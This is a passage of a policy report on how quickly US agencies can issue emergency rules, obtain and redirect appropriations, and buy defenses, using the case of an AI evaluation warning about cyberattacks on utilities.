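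In August 2025 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the railroads, holding that the continuing threat of cyberattacks was an emergency under the law governing TSA. It also held that TSA did not have to weigh costs and benefits, because that duty covers regulations and not directives (Justia, *Transportation Law Opinion Summaries*). In January 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, also rejected a challenge to emergency cybersecurity requirements for airports (Mealey's, *D.C. Circuit Panel Denies Airport Board Challenge To Cybersecurity Amendment*, 2026). The requirements gave airports 30 days to list their critical systems and 90 days to submit a plan for protecting them (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

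In 2025, however, the same Washington court struck down TSA's order that major airports physically screen their workers, because TSA had not taken public comments, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Behind Closed Doors No More* (2025).

### The vaccine-or-test standard

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has an emergency power much like TSA's. It can issue a temporary standard that takes effect on publication, without prior public comment, if workers face a grave danger from a harmful substance or a new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. It is then supposed to replace the temporary standard with a permanent one within six months.

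President Biden announced in September 2021 that OSHA would use this power against COVID-19, and OSHA published the standard eight weeks later, on November 5. By the Cato Institute's count, OSHA's ordinary major rules had taken ten years on average. The standard covered about 84 million people and required employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that their staff were either vaccinated or masked and tested weekly.

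The Supreme Court blocked OSHA's COVID-19 standard on January 13, 2022, by six votes to three, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*. The majority held that Congress had given OSHA power over dangers at work, whereas COVID-19 also spreads at home, in schools and at sports events. It noted that OSHA had never adopted such a broad public health measure in its half century, but said the agency could regulate jobs with a special risk, such as research on the virus. The dissenting justices argued that the law plainly covered a virus that spreads easily among coworkers. OSHA withdrew the standard later that month.

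On the same day, the Court allowed the vaccination rule for health workers in *Biden v. Missouri*. Both agencies had issued their Covid-19 rules without taking comments first. The Court upheld the health rule because Congress had let the health secretary set safety conditions for hospitals and other facilities that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programs. It blocked OSHA's standard because a majority thought the law did not authorize it, and a comment period would not have changed that.

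An AI rule could fail for the same reason. TSA's power covers transportation, so it cannot use a directive to protect hospitals or water utilities. An agency that stretched an old safety law to regulate AI developers in general would be in a position like OSHA's. A narrow order about a particular danger in the agency's own field would be easier to defend.

### Whether fast rules are worse rules

Agencies can evidently produce some analysis even when they issue a rule without proposing it first. In GAO's study, 93 percent of interim final rules from before and after the public health emergency included information on costs and benefits. Only 18 of the 55 pandemic rules, or 33 percent, did so. This gives some support to opponents of emergency rules, who often argue that comments and analysis catch mistakes and that skipping them makes rules worse. But 30 of the pandemic rules without this information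 were for one emergency loan program, whose basic terms Congress had set, and 18 of the other 25 included it. GAO checked only whether the information was there, not how good it was.

Agencies asked for comments after issuing 115 of the 116 interim final rules and received them on 109. They later issued final rules in 52 cases and discussed the comments in 49 of them. The other 64 rules, or 55 percent, had no later final rule. Some belonged to temporary programs that had ended, so a final version would have been pointless. The others remained in force as interim rules, and people who had sent comments could not tell whether anyone had acted on them.

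The pipeline directives illustrate both the problems with issuing rules quickly and the chance to correct them. Operators objected to the detailed technical requirements of July 2021, and the backlash forced TSA to revise them, according to The Record. A year later, after extensive discussion with industry, TSA (2022) announced that it was replacing many of them with required results and letting each company choose how to achieve them. A comment period might have produced the better version at the start, but it would also have left the pipelines without binding requirements for many more months. The directives' yearly expiry date gave TSA a regular occasion to fix its mistakes.

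### Whether an AI test result would be enough

Suppose a test shows that a new model can break into the control systems of water utilities, and an agency with clear power over those utilities orders them to disconnect the systems from the internet immediately. The agency would have to show good cause based on a forecast, because nobody has yet used the model to attack a utility. No court seems to have ruled on such a case.

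The agency would have some good arguments. In *Biden v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court accepted an expected surge of infections as grounds for skipping the usual wait. The Seventh Circuit called the cyber threat an emergency without requiring a single triggering event. A good evaluation also gives judges specific evidence to examine, such as the AI Security Institute's results for Claude Mythos Preview. A public proposal could do harm by telling attackers which weakness to look for and leaving it open during the comment period. Similarly, in the oil price cases, the warning would have caused the behavior that the rule was meant to stop.

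The utilities could reply that an evaluation shows what a model can do, but not who will use it or when. The government lost the Tennessee Gas and asylum cases over this kind of gap. The institute's simulation also had no active defenders, so it is weak evidence of the risk to a well-protected utility. The Seventh Circuit based its decision on TSA's own law, which is worded differently from the good cause exception. Courts read that exception narrowly, so the railroads' argument about a discrete event might do better under it. Models also improve every few months, and if each new result were good cause, agencies could avoid public comment on almost any rule about AI.

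Secrecy would be a further difficulty, because the NSA's benchmark for the most capable models is classified and courts want the evidence for good cause in the agency's record. In the railroad case, the judges relied only on what TSA had stated openly in its directives, not on the classified material it had submitted. An agency that could not publish a test result would need other public evidence of the danger.

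A test result alone would probably be too weak in most cases to justify skipping the usual wait. The agency would have a much stronger case if it could show that many utilities had the weakness and that criminals or foreign states already had access to a similar model. A short, narrow order would also help, because judges could more easily connect each duty to the danger. The agency would have to act quickly too.

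## How public money is approved and how fast it can be redirected

An agency with clear authority can issue an order in days, but it usually has to wait much longer for the money to buy something. The Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only under an appropriation made by law, and Congress funds most agencies through 12 annual appropriations bills. To pay for an unplanned defense, officials need to get funding in one of those bills or find a faster source. Through the regular process, the money arrives about two years after they recognize the need.

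### The budget cycle, with dates

Suppose officials recognized a need in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026. The White House released its budget request for that year on April 3, according to GovWin's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* (2026). A new need would normally go into the 2028 budget, because agencies start planning about 18 months before a fiscal year begins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025).

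Each agency settles its priorities over the summer and sends a request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, in September. OMB examiners review the request, and senior officials and the president decide what to keep. OMB then tells the agency how much it will get, which may be less than it asked for, in a stage known as "passback." The president must send the combined request to Congress by the first Monday in February. The request has no legal force, so officials spend the spring defending it to the committees that write the 12 appropriations bills.

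Once a bill becomes law, OMB has to apportion the money, which means releasing it to the agency by period or project. The agency can then obligate it by signing a contract or making another binding commitment.

| Step | Date for a need recognized in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agencies start planning the 2028 budget | Spring 2026 |
| Agency request reaches OMB | September 2026 |
| President's request due in Congress | February 1, 2027 |
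| Fiscal year 2028 begins | October 1, 2027 |
| Appropriations law, if Congress is as late as usual | Late January 2028 |
| Apportionment, if OMB takes about 30 days | Late February 2028 |

The agency could therefore sign a contract about 22 months after it recognized the need. If it recognized the need in October 2026, just after sending its request to OMB, it might have to wait for the 2029 budget, which would lengthen the delay to about 28 months. The Department of Education's *Budget Process* puts the full cycle for one year's budget, including spending and audit, at two and a half years or more. Agencies handle three budgets at once.

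Late appropriations laws also disrupt the next budget. According to the White House (2026), Congress passed only three of the 12 bills for 2026 in time for officials to use them in preparing the 2027 request. They wrote the rest of the request without knowing how much the agencies it covered would receive for 2026.

Congress can shorten the wait by adding money to a spending bill that has not yet passed. In early December 2026 all 12 bills for 2027 were unfinished, so members could still have added money for a need that arose in April. But that would have gone against the administration's plans, since its budget request would cut CISA by $707 million, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The agency already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025.

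### What an appropriation allows

The limits on purpose, time and amount apply even to very large balances. The Department of Defense began fiscal year 2026 with $382.4 billion that it had not committed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. It could spend that money during the funding lapse that autumn, but only for the purposes Congress had set when approving the money.

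Money for salaries and daily operations usually expires at the end of the fiscal year. Congress normally allows two years to commit money for defense research and three for buying equipment. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing more than Congress has provided. An official who knowingly breaks the law can face a fine or prison, although prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone under it.

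### Continuing resolutions

Congress has passed all its regular appropriations bills on time in only four fiscal years since 1977, most recently for 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026). When it is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at roughly last year's level. The service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) found that agencies spent an average of 118 days a year on stopgap money between 1998 and 2025. For 2025, Congress replaced all 12 bills with a full-year resolution.

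A continuing resolution especially hinders new defenses because it generally bars new programs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) bars agencies from starting or resuming any project that had no money in 2026. It also bars the Department of Defense from producing new items or increasing production rates. For example, CISA could keep running an existing program to scan federal networks, but it could not use the stopgap money to start a program that installs monitoring equipment at water utilities.

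These limits have delayed programs and raised costs. Before fiscal year 2018, the Department of Defense identified about 75 weapons programs that the ban on new starts would delay, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO (2026) reported that the cost of one contract to maintain military facilities more than doubled after delays linked to stopgap funding in 2024. The Space Force put its new programs for 2027 on hold until December, according to *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding* (Williams, 2026).

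Congress can write exceptions ("anomalies") into the resolution. The 2027 resolution lets the Department of Defense spend up to $2.853 billion on national security systems, the computer systems that handle classified or military information, despite the ban on new starts. But Congress turned down a White House request for $1 billion to begin building new battleships, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). An urgent cyber defense could get an exception, but someone would have to ask for it while Congress was writing the resolution.

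Programs can also draw on money from earlier years. In November 2026, the deputy director of Golden Dome, a large missile defense program, argued that the continuing resolution was not slowing the work, because the program was using money it had already committed from a multiyear law (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

### The lapses of 2025 and 2026

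If Congress passes neither a regular bill nor a continuing resolution, funding lapses and agencies must stop most work, except activities that protect life or property. Fiscal year 2026 had three lapses. The first covered the whole government and lasted 42 days from October 1, 2025. The second affected six of the bills and lasted three days from January 31, 2026. The third affected only DHS and lasted 75 days, from February 14 to April 30.

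CISA is part of DHS, so it went through all three lapses and had no current appropriation for 120 days, almost a third of the year. During the first lapse it furloughed 65 percent of its staff, according to Good Morning America. Three days before the third lapse began, acting director Gottumukkala testified in *Oversight Hearing* (2026) that CISA planned to keep 888 of its 2,341 employees at work. They could respond to imminent threats, share information about software flaws and run the operations center around the clock, but they could not develop new technical capabilities or write new guidance. Work on the incident reporting rule would stop, and binding directives to other agencies could be late.

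Much of CISA's work is preventive, so it is harder to justify as protection from an imminent threat. Work prompted by an evaluation warning would be harder to justify for the same reason.

Anthropic's announcement came during the third lapse. In mid-April President Trump ordered DHS to pay its staff with money from a 2025 tax and spending law, and furloughed employees returned. Even then, CISA needed a legal exception for any spending other than salaries, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA resources 'more limited than I would like' amid shutdown, top official says* (2026). CISA also canceled plans to take on summer interns from a government scholarship program for cybersecurity students.

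### Where fiscal year 2027 stands

Congress passed the continuing resolution for fiscal 2027 unusually early, partly because both parties wanted to avoid a shutdown before the November elections. The Senate approved it 90 to 6 in early August, and the House approved it 370 to 48 on September 1. It expires on December 11, 2026.

The regular bills made much less progress. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five drafts on November 16, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. On November 30, Trapnell (2026) reported that another continuing resolution was the most likely outcome. The White House had reportedly suggested that it run until March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. If it ran until March 31, most agencies couldn't use 2027 money for a new program until half the fiscal year had passed. If Congress misses the December deadline, the government will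 shut down for the third time in 2026.

Four senators also want any new stopgap funding bill to restrict the use of federal money for the war with Iran. Disputes like this can delay money for everything else in the bill, including defenses that nobody opposes.

### Moving money that Congress has already approved

The fastest source of money is often an agency's existing budget. Agencies can generally move money within one appropriation account, which is called reprogramming, unless Congress has restricted it. Moving money between accounts is called a transfer and is lawful only if a statute allows it.

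Congress limits how much money agencies can transfer between appropriations, and the limits vary widely. In fiscal year 2024, the Department of Defense could transfer up to $6 billion under its general authority, but only for unforeseen military needs with a higher priority than the original use, and not for anything Congress had already refused to fund. The homeland security appropriations acts have generally allowed DHS to transfer up to 5 percent of an appropriation, provided the receiving one grows by no more than 10 percent. DHS must notify the appropriations committees 30 days before a transfer and 15 days before using a reprogramming to create a new program. The health department can transfer up to 1 percent of an appropriation, and the receiving one can grow by no more than 3 percent.

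Agencies can therefore move some money within weeks. But it has to come from another program, which may be just as important for security, and they can move only what they have not yet committed. If a warning came in August, near the end of the fiscal year, many agencies would already have committed most of their money.

The 2019 dispute over the border wall shows why Congress keeps these limits. After Congress gave President Trump much less than he requested, the Department of Defense transferred $2.5 billion from other uses to build barriers. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the transfers were unlawful, but the Supreme Court had already let construction continue during the case. Some members of Congress now suspect that any wider power to move money would let a president spend it on projects they have rejected.

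### Funds set aside for emergencies

Congress can also put money into a fund in advance and let officials use it when a stated condition is met. For a cyberattack, the closest example is CISA's Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which Congress created in the infrastructure law of November 2021. The secretary of homeland security can open it by declaring a "significant incident" if one has happened or is likely to happen imminently and other resources are probably insufficient. CISA can then help public bodies and private companies respond and recover.

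The 2021 law provided $100 million for the fund, in yearly installments of $20 million from 2022 to 2026. The money remains available until September 30, 2028, and the power to declare an incident expires in November 2028. As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have declared an incident, so nobody knows how quickly the fund would work in practice. The fund is also small. It would come to about $316 each if split among the roughly 316,000 organizations that CISA's incident reporting rule might cover. It could pay for emergency teams at some of the worst-hit organizations, but it could not replace insecure equipment across a whole sector.

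A declaration based only on an evaluation warning would raise the same doubt as a claim of good cause, because a test does not show that an incident is imminent.

The Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, which Congress created in 2018 with $50 million, has a better record. The health secretary can use it in a declared public health emergency, or when an infectious disease emergency is likely to occur imminently and could threaten the country's health or security. In January 2020, within weeks of the first reports of COVID-19, the health department drew $105 million from the fund, and Congress later added much larger sums. Money in the fund does not expire, but its regular yearly additions have been small. It could pay for the first weeks of an outbreak response, but a vaccine would need a separate appropriation.

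The Public Health Emergency Fund dates from the 1980s. Congress kept its legal authority but stopped providing money, so the fund held about $57,000 when the government declared the opioid crisis a public health emergency in October 2017.

Some funds need Congress to renew their legal authority regularly as well as give them money. The Technology Modernization Fund pays to replace outdated federal computer systems, which are often easier to break into. Its authority now expires on December 11, 2026 (Smith 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). A law that encourages companies to share information about cyber threats expires the same day (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Congress would have to renew both, probably in the next stopgap funding bill.

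Britain's Contingencies Fund lets the Treasury advance money for urgent spending before Parliament votes on it. Departments repay the advance once Parliament has approved the money. The fund is normally limited to 2 percent of the previous year's approved spending. In March 2020 Parliament took days to pass a law raising the limit to 50 percent for one year.

### Why COVID-19 money came faster than Zika money

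When existing money is not enough, the president can ask Congress for a supplemental appropriation, which is extra money outside the yearly budget. It has no fixed size limit or timetable. Congress sometimes passes one in days but can also take most of a year.

| | Zika | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal request | February 22, 2016, about $1.9 billion | February 24, 2020, $2.5 billion |
| First passage by a chamber | May 2016 | March 4, 2020 |
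| Signed into law | September 29, 2016 | March 6, 2020 |
| Time from request to law | 220 days | 11 days |
| Amount | $1.1 billion | About $8.3 billion |

When President Obama sent the Zika request, the virus was spreading quickly in Latin America, and scientists were increasingly sure that it could cause severe brain damage in babies whose mothers caught it while pregnant. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and many argued that the administration should first use money left over from the 2014 Ebola outbreak. In April the administration redirected $589 million, most of it from Ebola programs. This kept work on mosquito control and vaccines going but made the request look less urgent.

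In May the Senate passed $1.1 billion and the House $622 million. Negotiators agreed on the Senate's amount, but Democrats blocked the compromise in June because it took money from other health programs and restricted funds for Planned Parenthood, which provides contraception and abortions. Florida confirmed the first local transmission in the continental United States in late July. In August the health secretary had to move another $81 million from other work. Congress approved the $1.1 billion in a continuing resolution just before the fiscal year ended.

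For COVID-19, Congress approved more than three times what the president had requested. About half of the White House's $2.5 billion request would have come from money Congress had already approved, including some for Ebola. Members of both parties thought the request was too small, and they treated the new money as emergency spending so they did not have to find matching cuts. The House passed the bill by 415 votes to 2 and the Senate by 96 to 1. Negotiators avoided the kind of unrelated dispute that had stopped the Zika money.

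Divided government and a presidential election can't explain the difference, because both years had them. It probably matters more that COVID-19 threatened everyone, while many members of Congress could see Zika as a danger mainly to pregnant women in a few warm places. When the request was made in February 2020, the United States had not yet reported a death from the virus, but outbreaks were growing quickly in Italy, Iran and South Korea, and stock markets fell sharply that day. Congress can evidently act on a forecast, though in this case it could already see outbreaks abroad.

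A funding request based only on an evaluation warning would probably be more like the Zika request of February 2016. It would rest on expert judgment about harm that had not yet reached most voters, and opponents could point to unspent money elsewhere. Approval would be more likely if attackers had already used a similar model against another country.

A continuing resolution can help an urgent response as well as hinder it, because Congress has to pass the resolution and members can attach emergency funding to it, as they did for Zika. For the resolution due in December 2026, the White House has requested money for defense, Golden Dome and wildfires, among other things.

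Congress can also use reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a spending bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Both chambers must first agree on a budget resolution and then pass the bill. In 2026 these two steps took from April to June for a $70 billion law on immigration enforcement and border security, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. The 2025 law that paid DHS salaries was also a reconciliation bill, and it gave defense about $157 billion that officials can commit until 2029. Such multi-year money avoids the yearly stops, but reconciliation usually works only when one party controls the presidency and both chambers. The administration put some of its largest defense priorities for 2027 into another reconciliation request, which Congress had not moved forward by September, according to Breaking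 Defense (2026).

### Reforming the Pentagon's budget process

The Department of Defense decides what to request through its own process, called planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE), whose basic design dates from the 1960s. In December 2021 Congress created a commission to study it. The commission's final report, *Defense Resourcing for the Future* (March 2024), found it too slow to keep up with new threats and technology. The department has to settle its spending roughly two years ahead and divide it among many narrow budget lines, so a manager who finds a better product partway through often cannot switch.

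The commission made 28 recommendations, including replacing PPBE with a new system. It wanted fewer and broader budget lines, more freedom to move money without first asking Congress, and permission to carry up to 5 percent of operating money into the next year. It also proposed letting some new programs start under a continuing resolution if the appropriations subcommittees in both chambers had already approved them. This last change would matter most for an urgent defense, because a continuing resolution otherwise bars new programs from starting.

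The department published a plan in January 2025 to carry out many of the recommendations. Most of the early progress seems to have come on steps it could take alone, such as improving training and sharing data better with Congress. The harder changes require Congress to give up some control, and the continuing resolution for 2027 still bars new defense programs unless it names an exception. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), published in June, found that the department still had to secure long-term money for weapons before it knew what the military would need.

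### Whether slow control is worth the delay

The strongest reason for a slow process is that Congress's power over money is one of its few reliable checks on a president. Under yearly bills, officials must explain their plans in public and compare them with other needs. A frightening test result could easily lead a government to spend a great deal on the wrong defense, especially when the companies that would sell it are among those warning about the threat.

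Fast spending also attracts fraud. During the pandemic the Small Business Administration lent about $1.2 trillion, much of it with few checks before payment. Its inspector general estimated in 2023 that more than $200 billion had gone to potentially fraudulent borrowers, while the agency put the likely figure at about $36 billion. Even the lower estimate is more than ten times CISA's annual budget.

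The slow process does not reliably prevent waste either. GAO found that defense officials have an incentive to award large contracts quickly so they don't lose the money to another program. Under this system, the Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that will go into storage because they don't meet soldiers' needs. Defenders of strict control can cite the headsets as a result of officials rushing to spend, while critics can answer that the budget rules created the rush.

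Much of the delay comes from Congress missing its own deadlines, so the two sides disagree less about the planning and hearings than it may seem. CISA went 120 days without a current appropriation in fiscal year 2026, and the delay did not lead to closer scrutiny of its programs. Members of Congress have proposed an automatic continuing resolution that would start whenever a bill was late, but Congress has never adopted one permanently. An automatic resolution would have kept CISA's staff at work in early 2026. It might also reduce the pressure to finish the regular bills, and agencies would then spend longer under rules that keep them from starting anything new.

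## How governments buy defenses, at normal and at urgent speed

Once officials have the authority and money for a defense, they usually still have to buy it from a company. The US military typically signs a contract of ordinary size about a month after asking for offers, but its major new weapons take more than 12 years on average to reach first use. Laws that protect competition explain a small part of that gap, and Congress has given agencies several ways around them in an emergency. The gap usually depends more on how developed the product is when officials decide to buy it.

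### The steps of an ordinary purchase

If CISA wants to buy a service that monitors water utilities' control systems for intruders, its staff first write a requirement describing what the service must do. They then do market research to learn which companies sell something suitable and at what price. Neither step has a fixed length.

A contracting officer, the official who can sign contracts for the government, then publishes a solicitation asking companies for offers. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, the default is "full and open competition", meaning any responsible company may make an offer. Evaluators compare the offers on price, technical quality and past performance, and the contracting officer awards the contract.

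A losing company can then protest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026), a protest to the agency or to GAO generally stops the contract until there is a decision, although the agency can override the stop for urgent reasons. GAO has 100 days to decide and reported meeting that deadline in every case in fiscal year 2025 (GAO, 2025). A company can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but a lawsuit usually takes longer, costs more and does not automatically stop the contract.

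Protests can hold up a purchase for years. The Labor Department spent several years trying to award a new contract for a job-training center in Kentucky, partly because companies kept protesting successfully. It then gave the existing operator a temporary contract without competition. GAO upheld a protest against that contract too, because the department had given other companies eight days to show they could do the work but signed before that deadline.

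After the award, a company that already sells the monitoring service can begin as soon as the utilities let its technicians in, while one that has to build the product first may need years.

The best measurements cover only the middle of this sequence, from solicitation to award. For Department of Defense contracts and orders above $250,000, the median time fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 days in 2022, according to Federal News Network. But GAO found that the median for those worth $50 million or more rose from 185 days to 255, while the median for smaller ones fell from 36 to 29. Competitive high-value purchases took 322 days, more than ten times as long as competitive contracts in general.

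The short medians include many orders under existing contracts, which do not need a new full competition, so the medians are a poor guide to how long an agency would take to buy from a company it has never dealt with.

Measured times for civilian agencies are scarcer. The Interior Business Center, a contracting office in the Interior Department, publishes planning goals that count time only after a contracting officer accepts a complete package with certified funding, a cost estimate, a description of the work and market research. A program office can spend months preparing that package. One estimate comes from a lawsuit about clearing debris after a tornado in Kentucky. The Army Corps of Engineers calculated that full competition would take six to nine months and even a streamlined version at least 30 days.

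### Security approval for cloud services

Many cyber defenses now run as cloud services, on the supplier's computers instead of the customer's. Before a federal agency uses one, the service normally needs approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services for the whole government. An agency may sign a contract and still have to wait for this approval before it can use the defense.

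At the start of fiscal year 2025, final approval took more than a year and sometimes almost two, according to FedRAMP (2025). The whole process was likely to take two to three years for a new cloud service, if its provider could find an agency to sponsor it. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and the program planned to finish 50 that year. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had complained in 2023 that a significant change to an approved service took 4 to 12 months to clear. A company that added a feature to detect a new kind of attack might therefore have had to wait most of a year before its federal customers could use it.

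FedRAMP cut its final review to under 30 days by September 2025, mostly by changing its priorities. Managers moved nearly all of the staff onto the backlog. The program's board also changed the purpose of the review, from trying to remove every risk in a service to making sure agencies had the information to judge those risks. That year FedRAMP approved 131 services through its traditional process and 13 through a pilot called 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks.

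The 30 days are a goal, and they do not cover a company's preparation or the independent assessment it needs before it applies. FedRAMP's *Getting Certified* explains that the clock stops whenever reviewers are waiting for the company, and that the program refuses requests to jump the queue. However, the program can set its own priorities. In August 2025, GSA, the agency that runs FedRAMP, announced priority for AI services that could meet the pilot's requirements within two months (GSA, 2025). Officials could presumably give cyber defenses similar priority after an evaluation warning.

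Fast reviews also depend on reviewers being at work. During the October and November 2025 government shutdown, reviewers could not meet with companies, and FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the first pilot phase ended with only 13 of 26 complete applications reviewed. The new process also took a long time to build. FedRAMP announced the first full certification at its Class C security level on November 2, 2026, about 19 months after GSA announced 20x in March 2025.

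### Major weapons and the middle tier

When the Department of Defense decides to buy a new missile, ship or aircraft, the product usually does not exist yet. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the department's most expensive programs, on which it expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion. Of these, 75 are major programs, 23 use a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, and six have not formally started.

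The major programs take just over 12 years on average from start to first usable version. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (Carson, 2026) gave the previous year's figure as almost 12. The true average is probably higher, because GAO had to leave out six programs that had not set a new delivery date. The 43 programs that had already delivered took about 11 years.

GAO blames the department's practice of fixing requirements, cost and schedule at the beginning and then spending years building to them, even if the threat or the technology changes. In April 2026 the Space Force canceled a new ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion, GAO reported in June. Successful commercial companies review their plans for a product at least every six months and drop technologies that are not ready. They save their largest investments until they have a working design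 for the simplest version that customers would find useful.

The middle tier is meant to produce a working prototype or get equipment into the field within five years. It helps much less than intended because 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. The department rates technologies on a nine-point scale, where a 7 means a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some programs entered with a 3 or 4, meaning engineers had only tested the idea or its parts in a laboratory. The Air Force's new engines for the B-52 bomber started on this route and now need 14 years from entry to first use.

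The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, reached full production within five years. All its critical technologies rated at least 7 when it entered the middle tier, and factories had been making earlier versions of the aircraft for decades. GAO recommended that programs on the fast route either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the department agreed.

Drones can take as long to buy as larger equipment. The Navy began a program for a very large undersea drone in 2017 and received the first prototype in September 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. The Navy expects the other four in January 2027.

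Most defenses against AI-enabled attacks would not need 12 years, because they would be software, services or medical supplies. The department has a separate route for software, which it made the preferred one in March 2025. Programs on that route generally have a year from first committing money to show that their software is good enough for real use. But a defense that depends on unfinished science, such as a sensor that detects unknown viruses in the air, could have the same problems as the middle-tier programs.

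### The urgent routes

The urgency exception lets an agency limit competition when its need is of "unusual and compelling urgency" and the government would otherwise suffer serious injury. The agency must still request offers from as many companies as practicable, but it can write its justification after signing the contract and publish it up to 30 days after the award. The contract may last only as long as the urgent need does, or until the agency could complete a competition, and no more than a year unless the agency head finds exceptional circumstances. For DHS, the limit is 150 days when it is responding to a disaster or a terrorist attack.

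Judges defer heavily to agencies on these decisions. After the Kentucky tornado, the Corps of Engineers chose one company for a 100-day contract because even 30 days was too long to wait. Competitors sued, arguing that storms and debris are common and that any injury was to Kentucky's residents, not the federal government. The court rejected both arguments. It held that serious harm to the public counts as harm to the government, and it asked only whether the agency's decision had a rational basis.

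An evaluation warning would therefore probably justify an urgent purchase more easily than it would justify issuing a rule without public comment, since judges read the good cause exception narrowly. But the agency would have to move quickly, because a lack of advance planning is not a legal reason to skip competition. Officials who received a warning in April and started buying in December would have a weaker case.

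A separate exception applies when a public solicitation would endanger national security. Officials might need it if attackers could learn from a request for offers which equipment has a flaw.

**Higher purchase thresholds.** Agencies can use simpler procedures for small purchases, and Congress has raised the dollar limits for purchases that the agency head decides will help defend against or recover from a cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological attack. The amounts below took effect on October 1, 2025, under *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a rule from the FAR Council, which writes the government's purchasing regulations.

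| Type of purchase | Normal limit | Defense or recovery, inside the US | Defense or recovery, outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-purchase, with almost no procedure | $15,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Simplified purchase | $350,000 | $1 million | $2 million |

Officials can also use simplified procedures to buy commercial products worth up to $15 million, rather than the normal $9 million, if the purchase supports such a defense. The wording covers "defense against" an attack, so an agency head could plausibly use these limits before an attack happens. The higher limits would be enough to put existing security software on one agency's network or to buy test kits for a few laboratories, but not to protect a whole sector.

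**Other transaction agreements** are exempt from most procurement law, including the competition act. The Department of Defense, DHS and the health department can use them without an emergency, mainly for research and prototypes. For a defense prototype, the agreement generally has to include a small business or a company that does little traditional defense work, or the companies must pay part of the cost. If the Department of Defense held a competition for the prototype and it worked, the department can order production from the same company without holding another one.

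The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, aims to sign such agreements within 60 to 90 days. GAO generally does not hear protests about who won, though it will consider whether the agency had the right to use this kind of agreement. Officials also give up some of the usual protections on price and auditing. When there is a warning but no attack yet, this is probably the most convenient route. However, it works best for prototypes, and somebody still has to manufacture the product in quantity.

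The Pentagon has an urgent capability route for equipment it can field in less than two years. A military command documents the need, and officials then shorten the reviews and accept a solution that meets most of that need. The cost must stay below the level of a major program.

The secretary of defense also has a stronger power called rapid acquisition authority. It covers equipment urgently needed to prevent deaths or the failure of a critical mission, including some needs that arise from cyberattacks. The secretary can set aside laws on requirements, testing and competition, and the goal is to sign a contract within 15 days. The secretary can also use money that Congress approved for something else, up to a yearly cap in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. These powers serve the armed forces, so they would not help a hospital or a water utility unless the military needed the same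 equipment itself.

### Mine-resistant vehicles and the Replicator drones

The Pentagon's record of urgent programs includes a famous success and a recent disappointment.

| | Mine-resistant vehicles | Replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Became a priority | May 2007 | August 2023 |
| Goal | 1,500 vehicles in Iraq by the end of 2007 | Several thousand cheap drones by August 2025 |
| Result at the deadline | Goal met | Hundreds of drones, according to press reports |
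| Money | More than $22 billion by mid-2009 | About $1 billion over two years |

Roadside bombs were the main killer of American troops in Iraq. Mine-resistant vehicles have a raised, V-shaped hull that deflects a blast from below, a design that armies in southern Africa had used since the 1970s. Several companies already made these vehicles, and American bomb-disposal teams had a few in Iraq. In January 2007 the Marine Corps signed contracts with nine companies after a competition. It ordered a few vehicles from each for testing, then placed larger orders with the companies whose vehicles passed.

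Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles the department's top purchasing priority that May, and Congress paid for them largely with emergency money. Factories were making more than 1,000 a month by the end of the year. The military tested vehicles, shipped them and improved the design at the same time. By July 2009 companies had built more than 16,000, and nearly 14,000 were in Iraq and Afghanistan.

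But the fast buying began late. Marines in western Iraq had asked for 1,169 such vehicles in February 2005, and their headquarters sent better-armored Humvees instead. The department's inspector general later criticized the Marine Corps for not acting on the request. The contracts came almost two years after the request, and Gates's order came more than two years after it. Escalating the request and deciding on it therefore took several times longer than the seven months from his order to the end-of-year goal.

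Buying quickly also left the military with many different models to maintain. Most were too heavy for Afghanistan's roads, so it bought a lighter type in 2009. Gates credited the vehicles with saving many lives, but the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later argued that they protected troops little better than much cheaper armored vehicles.

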